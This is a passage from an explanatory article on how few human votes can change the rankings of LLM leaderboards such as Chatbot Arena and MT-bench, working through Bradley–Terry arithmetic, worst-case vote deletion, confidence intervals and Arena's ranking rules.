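The deletion made GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 dated 6 November 2023, trade places with GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version dated 25 January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which of them ranked higher before the deletion.

In most places, Huang and colleagues name the January version as the original leader, and their appendix adds that it lost both of the deleted votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeats this account. It cannot be right, because deleting two of a leader's losses cannot drop it to second place. Deleting a loss leaves a model's actual wins unchanged but lowers its expected wins, since the model had some chance of winning that vote. The fit then has to raise the model's score to make expected and actual wins equal again, and the score also rises relative to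 every other model's.

Two accounts would fit this rule:

- The November version led, and the January version overtook it once its two losses were gone.
- The January version led, and the two losses belonged to the November version.

The first account matches the appendix, which prints two votes that the January version lost and lists the November version first in its entry for the top 5. One passage in the main text says that the November version lost both votes and rose from second place to first, but the same passage begins by calling that version the original leader.

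The wrong names may be left over from an earlier draft. In a September 2025 version, which treated ties differently, the January model ranked first, and the search deleted nine of its wins over the November model. The later paper's statement that the answers in the deleted votes were similar in content also seems to be left over, since GPT-5.1 rated them very different. The statement would fit an example in the slides by Huang and colleagues, a question about property law to which both models answered "latent ambiguity".

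The November version therefore probably led at first. The votes are public, so refitting the Bradley–Terry model to them would show whether it did. Under either account, deleting two votes changes the leader, so the main finding holds.

The two models are successive versions of one company's product, less than three months apart. A firm that picked the wrong one because of the leaderboard would have lost little, at least judging by these votes.

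### Why was MT-bench more stable?

Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of the 3,355 human votes on MT-bench to move first place from GPT-4 to Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic. (MIT News gives 83 of 2,575, a figure from an earlier version of the study.) Changing the top 5 took 110 deletions.

The authors suggest two reasons for this stability. Specialists wrote the 80 questions to bring out differences between models, whereas Arena's visitors ask whatever they like. The annotators were also more skilled than an average visitor. Both reasons are plausible, but the study didn't test either separately.

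MT-bench also has only six models, while the Chatbot Arena dataset has 64, so the top model on MT-bench is less likely to have another close behind it. The top 5 of six models is also hard to change, because the set changes only if the last-place model overtakes another.

The number of votes per model doesn't explain the difference. Each vote involves two models, so models average about 1,100 votes on MT-bench and about 1,800 on Chatbot Arena.

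Huang and colleagues tested how much rivals matter by removing every vote on the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data and searching again. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions instead of 2. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. The remaining votes came from the same crowd and the same kind of prompts, so better voters or questions cannot explain the increase. Still, 63 votes are only about 0.1% of the original dataset, far below the 2.7% for MT-bench. Fewer close rivals explain part of that difference, and a wider lead, better questions and better annotators may explain the rest.

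MT-bench's ranking isn't stable at every position either. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested the top 2, which Huang and colleagues had skipped, and changed it by deleting 13 votes, or 0.39%. Changing first place takes seven times as many deletions. The judges' skill cannot explain this difference, because the same people judged answers to the same questions at every position. The claim that MT-bench is robust at the 1% level therefore applies at most to the sets that Huang and colleagues tested.

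### Basketball and tennis

The authors also tested sports data to check whether the problem is peculiar to language models. For basketball, they took games from all NBA seasons and kept the 50 teams with the most games. Deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. For tennis, they took the ten leading men of the 2024 season and their matches against one another from 2020 to 2024. They left out players with fewer than 20 matches, since a small deletion could otherwise remove a player's entire record.

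Huang and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry rankings are generally unstable when the leading competitors are close together. The NBA data fit this view. The NBA dataset is the largest of the nine, yet only the human votes on Chatbot Arena required deleting a smaller share of the data to change the ranking.

The basketball ranking is odd because it gives each team a single score for its whole history, even though players and coaches change. Few fans would ask which team is best in that sense, so the example is more useful for illustrating the mathematics than for learning about basketball. The tennis dataset covers a shorter period but is very small, with 278 matches among ten players. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed its top 8 by deleting one match.

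### Old votes and the present leaderboard

The Chatbot Arena result comes from an old dataset. Its leading models were versions of GPT-4, and others included Qwen1.5, Gemini Pro and Vicuna, none of which would rank near the top in 2026. Its 57,477 votes are less than 0.1% of the 82 million that Arena had collected by June 2026. The figure of two removals therefore applies to that dataset and can't be carried over to today's leaderboard. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reran the search on the same votes, so their study doesn't cover today's leaderboard either.

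Some sensitivity probably remains in larger datasets. In the abstract of their 2026 keynote talk, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues state that sensitivity "does not disappear as data accrues". The tiny score gaps in Arena's July 2025 example also suggest this. However, someone would have to run the search on the current votes to find out how many deletions would change the current list.

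Arena also cited new votes in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which objected that large developers could test many private variants of a model on the platform and publish only the best result. Arena said this raised a model's score by only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

That reply applies to a model that was lucky in its early votes, since new votes correct such luck. But new votes cannot separate two models that people like equally well, and the order of those models can still depend on a small fraction of the votes, however many votes are collected.

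### Careless, reversed and added votes

To study voters who don't care about the answers, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced votes with random verdicts instead of deleting them. According to Huang and colleagues, the study found that replacing 10% of the votes could move two models by up to five ranks. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, that would be about 5,700 replacements, compared with two deletions.

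The two numbers measure different things. Random verdicts pull every result towards an even split. If a model wins 60% of its votes against another, replacing a tenth of those votes with random verdicts lowers its expected share to 59%. All the gaps shrink, but no one model benefits, so it takes many such votes to change an order. The deletion method instead searches for the votes that most affect one particular comparison. Zhao and colleagues also followed only three models, so their result may not be typical of the whole leaderboard.

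Reversing a vote usually has more effect than deleting it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. For two evenly matched models, one reversal moves the gap about twice as far as one deletion. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 46 reversals on MT-bench, compared with 92 deletions, and 3 reversals on Chatbot Arena, compared with 5 deletions. A few of the wrong clicks Broderick remarked on can therefore matter more than the same number of missing votes, because each wrong click records a reversed vote.

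Adding votes was less effective than removing them in these tests. On Chatbot Arena, nine additional votes changed the leader. On MT-bench, Vision Arena and Webdev Arena, the search found no set of added votes that changed the leader, even when the set equaled 5% of the dataset. As with deletions, such a set may still exist.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate manipulation in a dataset of 1.7 million votes, about thirty times as large as the one with 57,477. According to Huang and colleagues, this study showed that a few hundred dishonest votes, roughly 0.02% of the total, could significantly change the top ranks. A platform can look for adversaries and block them, but this would not help when two honest votes happen to decide first place.

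A platform can also change its own ranking by retiring a model and deleting all its votes. Other models then lose a common opponent, and their scores shift. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. This changed the rank of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. Removing the most influential model from MT-bench deleted 30% of the votes but didn't change the order of the other five models.

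## Why can so few votes be enough?

Deleting two votes can change which model ranks first when the top two scores are almost equal and the two results were unlikely under the fitted scores. The small gap matters far more than how unlikely the results were, because an unlikely result has at most twice the effect of a result between equally rated models, while one score gap can easily be fifty times as wide as another.

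### The effect of one deletion

The following example illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers, not findings from any of the studies. One model has 5,000 votes, and every other model's score stays fixed.

The Bradley–Terry fit sets a model's score so that its expected wins equal its actual wins. Raising the score increases the expected wins from each vote at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of winning that vote. Oyarhoseini and colleagues call the sum of these rates over all the model's votes its information. An even vote adds 0.25, and a vote in which one side had a 90% chance of winning adds 0.09. If a model has 5,000 votes and the average rate is 0.2, its information is 5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000, so raising its score by 0.001 adds one expected win.

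Suppose that someone deletes a vote that the model lost despite a 90% chance of winning. Its actual wins stay the same, but its expected wins fall by 0.9. To restore the balance, its score has to rise by

0.9 / 1,000 = 0.0009, or 0.16 leaderboard points

Two such deletions raise the model's score by 0.31 points, which is enough to pass a rival only if the rival led by about 0.3 points or less. A rival with a 0.3-point lead would be expected to win 5,004 of 10,000 votes against the model.

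Deleting a loss to an equal opponent would raise the score by 0.09 points, so closing the same gap would take four such deletions, compared with two when the losses are upsets. No deletion could raise the score by more than 1/1,000, or 0.17 points, because a model's chance of winning is never more than 1, so two deletions can close only a tiny gap.

The two deletions move the score by about one eighteenth of its standard error, which is the typical size of the error from having only a sample of the possible votes. With the other scores fixed, the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the information, or 0.032 (5.5 points).

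The scores of two such models both have sampling error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × 5.5, or 7.8 points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 15.2 points here. Closing a gap of exactly that size takes 0.0877/0.0009, or about 97 deletions. That is 0.17% of a dataset with 57,477 votes, so even a gap that just passes a significance test can depend on a very small share of the votes.

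Holding the other scores fixed is an approximation, but it is accurate when a model has many different opponents, since no single opponent's score then moves much. It is accurate even in the earlier four-model example. B had 100 votes with p(1 − p) = 0.24, so its information was 24. The approximation therefore gives a change of 0.6/24 = 0.025 in B's score when one of its losses to D is deleted, which matches the table.

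### Votes on the two models themselves

The decisive votes that Huang and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena all involved at least one of the two models that swapped ranks. Symmetry explains why votes between other models have so little effect. If A and B have nearly equal scores and have met each opponent equally often, a vote between C and D moves A's and B's scores by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Such votes mattered in the four-model example because A had met only C and B had met only D, an extreme that Arena's matching avoids.

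The symmetry is never perfect, so votes between other models can still have some influence on a model's ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues found that adding rigged votes could change the ranking of a target model that wasn't in any of those matchups.

The search may delete direct votes between the two models or upsets involving other models. Deleting a direct win for the leader over an equally strong runner-up lowers the leader's score and raises the runner-up's. If each model has an information of 1,000, the gap shrinks by 0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.001. Deleting the runner-up's loss to a model it had a 90% chance of beating shrinks the gap slightly less, by 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009. But the more votes the leader has, the less deleting one moves its score. Once the leader's information is more than 1.25 times the runner-up's, deleting the upset loss shrinks the gap more than deleting the direct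 win.

This bears on which GPT-4 version led Chatbot Arena before the deletion. Both deleted votes were upsets, losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th in Huang and colleagues' main text. Huang and colleagues also report that the November version, GPT-4-1106-preview, was in more votes than any other model. If it had been the runner-up, deleting one of the January version's wins over it would have closed the gap faster than deleting any of its losses to other models, so the search should have selected direct votes between the two. It selected upsets instead, which fits the other account, in which the November version led and the two losses belonged to the January version.

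A model can also lose its place even if it has many votes. One of the two GPT-4 versions had the most votes in the dataset and the other had a sizable number, yet deleting two votes was enough to change the ranking.

### Removing the close rivals

On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 2 deleted votes with all models present, 38 without the second-placed model, and 63 without the models in second to fifth place. The arithmetic above gives a rough estimate of the gap in each case. An average model in this dataset had about 1,800 votes, which gives an information of 360 if p(1 − p) again averages 0.2. Deleting 2 upsets would then close a gap of 0.9 points, deleting 38 would close a gap of about 16 points, and deleting 63 would close a gap of about 27 points. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the models concerned may have had more votes than average and the deleted votes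 may have been less surprising.

Among the pairs of models that traded places in the tests, those with closer scores also tended to need fewer deletions. The 50 basketball teams averaged about 4,400 games each, so a shortage of games cannot explain why deleting 17 was enough.

### A small share of all votes

Even 63 deletions are a small share of the dataset's 57,477 votes, but most of those votes provide little information about the top two models. With 64 models, the average model takes part in 1 of every 32 votes, or 3.1%. If the platform added another 64 models with as many votes each, the total would double and 63 deletions would be half as large a share of it, even if the evidence on the top two stayed the same.

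Dividing the number of deletions by the votes on an average model gives a fairer comparison between datasets. On MT-bench, the 92 deletions that changed the leader are 8% of an average model's votes. On Chatbot Arena without its close rivals, 63 deletions are 3.5%. By this measure, the MT-bench ranking is a little over 2 times as stable, compared with about 25 times when deletions are measured against all votes. Most of the difference that remains after removing the close rivals therefore comes from the number of models on the two lists.

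The 1% convention is also very demanding for a long list. On Chatbot Arena it allows 574 deletions, almost a third of an average model's votes. Ignoring ties, a model that wins 70% of 1,800 votes has 540 losses. Deleting all of them would stay within the limit and leave the model unbeaten, with an infinite score and first place. Collecting more votes wouldn't change this, because the losses would grow in proportion to the limit. We therefore learn little when a list of 64 models fails the 1% test, and the number of deletions needed to change first place is more informative. A first place that 2 deletions can change is much weaker than one that takes 500, though both fail the test.

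### What happens as votes accumulate

Suppose that a model takes part in a share s of N votes and that p(1 − p) averages v, so its information is svN. If each deleted vote lowers its expected wins by r (0.9 in the example), the number of deletions that closes a gap g is

m = g × svN / r

When the true gap is fixed, m grows in proportion to N, so the fraction of votes that must be deleted, m/N = gsv/r, does not depend on N. Ten times as many votes require ten times as many deletions.

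A gap that is only just significant behaves differently, because the smallest significant gap shrinks as votes accumulate. For two models with equal information, it is 1.96 × √(2/(svN)). Putting this in place of g gives

m = 1.96 × √(2svN) / r

The number of deletions now grows with the square root of N, so the fraction of votes deleted shrinks as N grows. The table continues the example with two models that have equal numbers of votes.

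| Votes on each model | Deletions to close a fixed gap of 15.2 points | Share of one model's votes | Smallest significant gap, in points | Deletions to close it | Share of one model's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 97 | 1.9% | 15.2 | 97 | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | 974 | 1.9% | 4.8 | 308 | 0.6% |
| 500,000 | 9,740 | 1.9% | 1.5 | 974 | 0.2% |

Collecting more votes makes it possible to tell smaller gaps between models from zero, and it raises the number of careless votes needed to reverse a given gap. But it doesn't widen the gap itself, so the fraction of votes needed to reverse the order settles at a value that depends on how far apart the models really are.

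If voters like two models equally, the measured gap between them is only sampling error, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. With 5,000 votes on each model, deleting about 34 votes would be enough to reverse the order half the time. With 500,000 votes on each, it would take about 335 deletions, a much smaller share of the votes.

### Signal and noise

Broderick and colleagues describe the same dependence for a wide class of statistical estimates. They call the change that would reverse a conclusion the signal. For the order of two models, the signal is the score gap. The noise is the standard error of the gap multiplied by √N, which removes the effect of the number of votes. They calculate it from the influence scores ψₙ:

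noise² = (1/N) × Σ (Nψₙ)²

The third quantity is the shape, which is the sum of the largest αN influence scores that support the conclusion, divided by the noise. The change that AMIP predicts is therefore the noise times the shape, and AMIP predicts a reversal when

signal / noise ≤ shape

The shape depends mainly on the fraction α that one may delete, and it cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, this upper limit is 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues found a shape of 0.0266 when the influence scores followed a normal distribution and 0.0022 when they followed a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common. Extreme values make the shape smaller because they increase the noise, which is in the denominator, more than they increase the sum.

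A significance test compares the same signal-to-noise ratio with 1.96/√N. This threshold falls towards zero as N grows, while the shape settles at a value above zero. With normally distributed influence scores and α = 1%, the threshold equals the shape at about 5,400 observations. In larger datasets, deleting 1% of the data can change a statistically significant conclusion. With 57,477 observations, the deletion could reverse a gap of up to 6.4 standard errors. These figures are only a guide for leaderboards, because most votes there involve neither of the two models and have almost no influence on the gap.

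A few votes can decide a ranking even when the data are good and the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated datasets of 5,000 points in which a straight line was the correct model and no points were aberrant. When the points scattered widely around the line and varied little along the horizontal axis, AMIP predicted that deleting less than 1% of them would reverse the sign of the slope. Likewise, if every Arena visitor voted carefully and the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true, the order of two models with close scores would still depend on a few votes. Mistaken clicks can add to the problem.

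A conclusion that two models are tied is no safer. In the example, if the two models have identical scores, deleting about 97 well-chosen votes is enough to give either one a statistically significant lead. Broderick and colleagues show that, whatever fraction of the data one may delete, a finding of no significant difference can be overturned once the sample is large enough.

When the signal-to-noise ratio is too low, they advise asking a different question or using different data. Readers of a leaderboard can be much more confident about whether the leader is better than the twentieth model than about whether it is better than the second, because the signal is larger. Huang and colleagues suggest ways to improve the data, such as more careful annotation and prompts that bring out differences between models.

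### Is it only a near tie?

If deleting two votes changes the leader, that may show only that two models are nearly tied. Any list sorted by score has to put one of them first, so a tiny change in the data can reverse their order.

The arithmetic supports this objection, and so does another experiment by Huang and colleagues. They deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. On Chatbot Arena with human votes, the leader kept first place in 77% of trials, and in 97% when they deleted only 0.1%. In each of the other eight datasets, the leader kept first place every time.

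These rates allow a rough estimate of the gap. Deleting a random 1% of the votes typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. For this to change the leader in 23% of trials, the original gap must have been about 7% of its standard error. The trials with 0.1% deleted give an estimate of about 6%. Two equally good models would produce such a small gap only about one time in 20. The count of two votes therefore comes from an unusually small gap and is also the lowest of the paper's nine counts, so it is a poor guide to how many votes usually decide first place.

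Huang and colleagues accept that narrow margins explain the sensitivity, but they write in their keynote abstract that people hope the top model will also do best on future tasks. A firm summarizing sales reports, for instance, will use its own prompts. Tamara Broderick told MIT News that nobody can assume the top model will do best on future tasks if first place depends on two or three votes out of tens of thousands.

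A bare list of ranks is inadequate even when two models are nearly tied, because it doesn't show whether the lead is 0.3 points or 30. But choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied models makes little difference on prompts like those in the dataset, so Broderick's warning matters mainly when the reader's tasks differ from the ones that people voted on.

Another invented example shows how much a difference in tasks matters. Half of all prompts are about coding. Model A wins 55% of its votes against model B on those prompts and 45% on the rest, so the two are tied overall. If the share of coding prompts rises from 50% to 51%, A takes a lead of 0.7 points. That is more than the gap two deletions closed in the first example, so the order of two models that close could depend on which visitors happened to come that week. A lead of 15.2 points, which took 97 deletions to close, would remain after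 a shift of about 20 percentage points in the mix of prompts.

The number of deletions is therefore a reasonable but pessimistic warning about small changes in the tasks. Worst-case removal specifically deletes votes that favour the leader, whereas a new set of tasks isn't chosen to hurt the leader. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a result that fails their test as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, but they don't recommend discarding it.

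The count is much less informative about large changes. A firm that needs a model only for coding should choose A in this example, where it leads by 35 points, even if B is first overall. Deleting votes from the overall ranking wouldn't reveal this. The firm would need a ranking based on coding votes alone, or a test on its own tasks.

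## Do confidence intervals already give the warning?

Arena publishes a confidence interval beside each model's score, so readers can see that the scores are uncertain without searching for decisive votes. When Arena changed its ranking method in November 2025, it pointed out that it had always reported these intervals and shown the ties they imply.

For the two-vote result on Chatbot Arena, the intervals gave a warning. The gap between the top two models was only about 7% of its standard error, so their intervals must have overlapped almost completely. But a small share of the votes can also determine the order of two models whose intervals are well apart, and then the intervals give no warning.

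### How Arena calculates an interval

Scores would be slightly different if other visitors had voted. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If the voting were repeated many times, with a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, which is the score the fit would give with unlimited votes from the same source.

The bootstrap imitates new samples by redrawing votes from the existing ones. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes how the leaderboard did this. The program drew N votes at random from the N it had, putting each vote back before the next draw, so some votes appeared several times and others not at all. It fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the redrawn votes and repeated the process 100 times. The median of a model's 100 scores became its published score, and their spread set the limits of its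 confidence interval.

With 1.7 million votes and 138 models, this took 19 minutes. Clayton, who contributed code to the project, reduced it to 8 seconds. He grouped identical votes into about 22,000 kinds, and his program draws how many times each kind appears. At first he tried keeping or dropping all votes of one kind together, but the results were very different because the bootstrap has to draw each vote separately.

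A formula can replace the redrawing. Chiang and colleagues used the "sandwich" estimator, which one can write with the same influence scores that AMIP uses. If ψₙ is the influence of vote n on a score or a score gap, then

standard error² = Σ ψₙ²

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The name comes from the matrix form for all the scores at once:

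(XᵀVX)⁻¹ [Σ (yₙ − pₙ)² xₙxₙᵀ] (XᵀVX)⁻¹

The sandwich formula places the squared prediction errors between two copies of the same matrix. A simpler formula would replace them with p(1 − p), their average value if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Because the sandwich formula uses the actual errors, it remains valid in large samples even when the model is only an approximation.

In the earlier example with four models and 300 votes, the squared influences on A's lead over B add up to 0.125, so the standard error is 0.354, or 61 leaderboard points. A leads by 70 points, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from −50 to +191.

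Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods on 213,576 real votes and on simulated ones. They report in an appendix that the two methods' intervals often looked identical. In the simulations, where they knew the true scores, the intervals contained those scores about as often as intended. They chose the sandwich method because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

The public leaderboard nevertheless kept using the bootstrap until 23 July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). It then switched to a closed-form calculation, which needs no redrawing. The calculation is based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, which leads to the sandwich formula. An M-estimator maximizes or minimizes a sum over the data, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. LMArena later released this calculation as part of Arena-Rank.

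### Sampling error and dependence on a few votes

The standard error and AMIP use the same influence scores. The standard error combines the squares of all the scores to measure how much a new random sample would change the result, whereas AMIP adds up only the largest scores that favour the leader.

Suppose that 10,000 votes each move the gap between two models by the same amount ψ, half of them upwards and half downwards. In a random sample most of these effects cancel, so the standard error is √10,000 × ψ, or 100ψ. A lead becomes statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, which is 196ψ. If the deleted votes all favour the leader, their effects add up instead of cancelling, so deleting 196 votes, or about 2% of the total, is enough to close that lead.

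Huang and colleagues therefore describe the two checks as complementary. Their random-deletion test is closer to the bootstrap than to worst-case removal. In that test, the leader changed only on Chatbot Arena.

Surviving all 100 trials is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because deleting a random 1% of the votes barely changes the gap between two models. A leader ahead by 0.3 standard errors would have an 87% chance of surviving them all, even though about 38% of bootstrap redraws would put the other model first. The test shows that losing a few random votes does little harm, but a leader can pass it without a statistically significant lead.

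### The earlier ranking rule

Until November 2025, Arena used the intervals to decide the ranks themselves:

rank of model m = 1 + number of models whose lower endpoint is above m's upper endpoint

A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share a rank. Arena still uses this formula for the best rank in a model's rank spread.

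The next table applies the rule to LMArena's July 2025 example.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank under the earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61 to 1130.53 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.88 | 1082.00 to 1113.77 | 2 |
| grok-4-0709 | 1093.34 | 1078.44 to 1108.25 | 2 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.39 | 1072.86 to 1085.92 | 2 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.14 | 1071.33 to 1084.94 | 2 |
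| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.80 | 1064.55 to 1085.05 | 2 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.48 | 1067.19 to 1081.78 | 3 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.28 | 1063.70 to 1078.85 | 3 |
| llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38 to 1075.04 | 4 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31 to 1067.22 | 6 |

Five models share second place. The rule can also favour a model simply because its score is less certain. The scores of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and deepseek-r1-0528 differ by a third of a point, but the Gemini model ranks second and the DeepSeek model third. The Gemini model's interval is wider, so its upper endpoint is higher.

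Chiang and colleagues show that if every interval contains its model's true score, the rule gives no model a worse rank than its true one, though it may give some a better one. Ordinary 95% intervals don't reliably meet this condition, because with 50 models, two or three intervals will miss the true score on average. The guarantee therefore requires wider intervals, designed to contain all the true scores at once.

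### Deletions that change the first-ranked group

Huang and colleagues also searched for deletions that change the group of models in first place under this rule. They counted any model joining or leaving the group as a change.

| Dataset | Judge | Deletions that changed the top score | Deletions that changed the first-ranked group | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 29 | 0.05% |
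| Search Arena | people | 61 | 25 | 0.10% |
| Chatbot Arena | language models | 9 | 75 | 0.15% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 | 125 | 0.42% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 160 | 1.52% |
| MT-bench | language models | 40 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 | 92 | 2.74% |

(The paper prints 4.00% for the model-judged MT-bench data, but 40 of 2,400 is 1.67%. The human-judged MT-bench ranking is therefore the most stable of the seven, not the model-judged one.)

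The rule helps on Chatbot Arena with human votes. The top two models are so close that they share first place, and deleting the two decisive votes only reverses their order within the group. It took 29 deletions to bring another model into the group. But in four of the seven datasets, deleting less than 1% of the votes was enough to change the group.

Search Arena is the only dataset where the group changed after fewer deletions than the top score did. The July 2025 example shows how this can happen. The second model would have to make up 26.19 points to take the top score from gemini-2.5-pro. It would share first place once the upper endpoint of its interval reached the lower endpoint of the leader's, which is 3.84 points away. If the intervals keep their widths, closing the smaller gap takes roughly a seventh as many deletions.

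When one model holds first place alone, changing first place under the interval rule never takes more deletions than changing it by score. If deleting votes gives a challenger a higher score than the old leader, the challenger's upper endpoint lies above its own score and the old leader's lower endpoint lies below its own, so the challenger no longer ranks behind the old leader.

The counts for Webdev Arena conflict with this. In Huang and colleagues' example, the top model there lost its sole first place after 160 deletions, although 18 were enough to change which model had the top score. If both counts use the same votes and treat ties the same way, 18 deletions must also be enough to end the model's sole first place. The identical counts for MT-bench are odd too, because as two scores approach each other, their intervals start to overlap before the scores are equal.

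A likely reason is that the search selected votes by their effect on the score gap and recalculated the intervals and ranks only afterwards. A search aimed at the interval endpoints might find smaller sets of votes.

A small movement can always change a group with a sharp boundary if some model is close to that boundary. For example, the interval of the last model in the July 2025 table overlaps that of deepseek-r1-0528 by 0.03 points, and without that overlap, the last model would fall from sixth place to seventh. A 90% or 99% interval would only move the boundary and put other models near it.

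Bootstrapped ranks can change even when no votes are deleted. With 100 redraws, an interval's endpoint typically has a random error of about a quarter of a standard error, or nearly a point for the models with the narrowest intervals in the table. A second run could therefore change a borderline model's rank. The closed-form intervals don't have this random error.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity they found doesn't come only from ignoring statistical uncertainty. Their counts show that deleting a few votes can change the published group. But a model that joins the group may have moved only from just outside the boundary to just inside it, which is a smaller change than two clearly separated models trading places. The arithmetic of influence scores is stronger evidence that confidence intervals don't fully capture this sensitivity, because it also applies to statistically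 significant gaps.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a clear difference

Two models can be statistically distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean a tie. For example, suppose one model scores 1500 ± 6 and another 1490 ± 6, both with 95% intervals, so the intervals overlap between 1494 and 1496.

Each score has a standard error of 6/1.96, or 3.06 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.06² + 3.06²), or 4.33 points. The gap of 10 points is 2.3 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The gap would be statistically significant in a direct test at the usual 5% level.

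The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 12 points, while a direct test of the gap finds a significant difference above 8.5. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, which is smaller than the sum of the errors themselves. For intervals of equal width, requiring no overlap amounts to a test at about the 0.6% level instead of 5%.

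In the July 2025 example, deepseek-r1-0528 leads gemini-2.5-flash by 13.2 points. Their intervals overlap, but z is about 2.75 if the errors are independent. gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 leads o3 by 18.5 points, with z of about 2.1, yet both ranked second under the earlier rule.

The errors usually aren't quite independent, since one fit produces all the scores. A direct vote between two models raises one score and lowers the other, which makes the gap less certain. Shared opponents can have the opposite effect, because an error in an opponent's score moves both models' scores in the same direction. In the example with scores of 1500 and 1490, a correlation of −0.4 between the errors would reduce z to 1.95, just below the usual threshold.

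The choice of reference model also affects the intervals. If a platform fixes one model's score at 1,114, that score has no sampling error, and the uncertainty about that model becomes part of the uncertainty in every other score. The uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores does not depend on which model is the reference.

An interval for the gap itself is therefore better. The bootstrap version subtracts one score from the other in each redraw and measures the spread of the differences, while the sandwich version uses each vote's influence on the gap. Someone who tests many pairs still needs a stricter threshold than 5%, because a list of 64 models has 2,016 pairs and some will look different by chance.

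### Votes from the same person

The usual confidence intervals treat every vote as independent, but votes from the same person can be correlated. For instance, a visitor who likes long answers will repeatedly favour wordy models.

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. Some users voted far more often. To test a method for detecting abnormal behaviour, Chiang and colleagues sampled 25 ordinary users who had each cast at least 50 votes. Their examples of abnormal users included someone who sent "hi" 100 times.

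A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If each person casts k votes and the effects of any two of those votes on a gap have correlation ρ, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 2.7 votes per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, intervals should be only about 4% wider, though a few very active voters would increase that correction. On MT-bench, 58 people cast 3,355 votes, or about 58 each, and the same correlation would make the correct intervals nearly twice as wide. Those votes also share just 80 questions. MT-bench's votes may be the least independent of any dataset's, although its ranking was the most stable under worst-case removal. The 92 votes whose deletion changed its leader are fewer than two average judges cast, although one judge's votes wouldn't all favour the same model.

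A bootstrap can allow for this by redrawing people instead of votes, which keeps each person's votes together. This grouping makes sense because one person's votes share a cause, whereas the identical results in Clayton's failed attempt did not.

To reduce repetition in its data, Arena strengthened a filter in July 2025 that limits the number of votes kept on the most frequently submitted prompts. The filter removes around 10% of all votes. But Arena's video leaderboards, launched the next month, let several people vote on the same pair of videos, so those votes are all affected by whatever was good or bad about those two clips.

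Huang and colleagues point out that AMIP doesn't require independent votes. If deleting 29 votes changes the group, that is true of the dataset whether or not people voted independently.

### Changing visitors and prompts

Intervals also assume that all votes come from one stable mix of visitors and prompts. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that a fit to all the votes together approaches the true scores as votes accumulate, provided such scores exist. Arena uses this kind of fit, which does not adapt if the mix changes. An Elo-style method can adapt because it updates after each vote, but its scores never converge.

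A change in the crowd can be hard to recognize, as the unexplained 49-point gap between two versions of GPT-4 on the 2023 leaderboard shows. Chiang and colleagues put the older version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. They needed those votes to learn that a change in the crowd was a less likely explanation for the gap.

Even a stable crowd may differ from the people who use the ranking. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A confidence interval measures the error in estimating this crowd's preferences, not how much they differ from the preferences of people who work at a hospital or a law firm.

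More votes can make this problem harder to notice. In the previous section's example, 5,000 votes on a model gave a standard error of 5.5 points, so the interval was about ±11 points. With 500,000 votes, it would be ±1.1 points. If a firm's own prompts moved the score by 5 points, the firm's score would be inside the first interval but far outside the second.

### Uneven sampling and selected results

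In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues objected that Arena drew proprietary models more often than others. Arena answers in its published policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased, whatever each model's chance of being drawn.

Reweighting corrects for how often each pair of models meets but makes the scores less precise. If half the votes have weight 1 and half have weight 3, they provide about as much information as 80% as many equally weighted votes, and the intervals are 12% wider. LMArena saw wider intervals and more ties when it introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025. Models that rarely appear still have less certain scores than the leaders.

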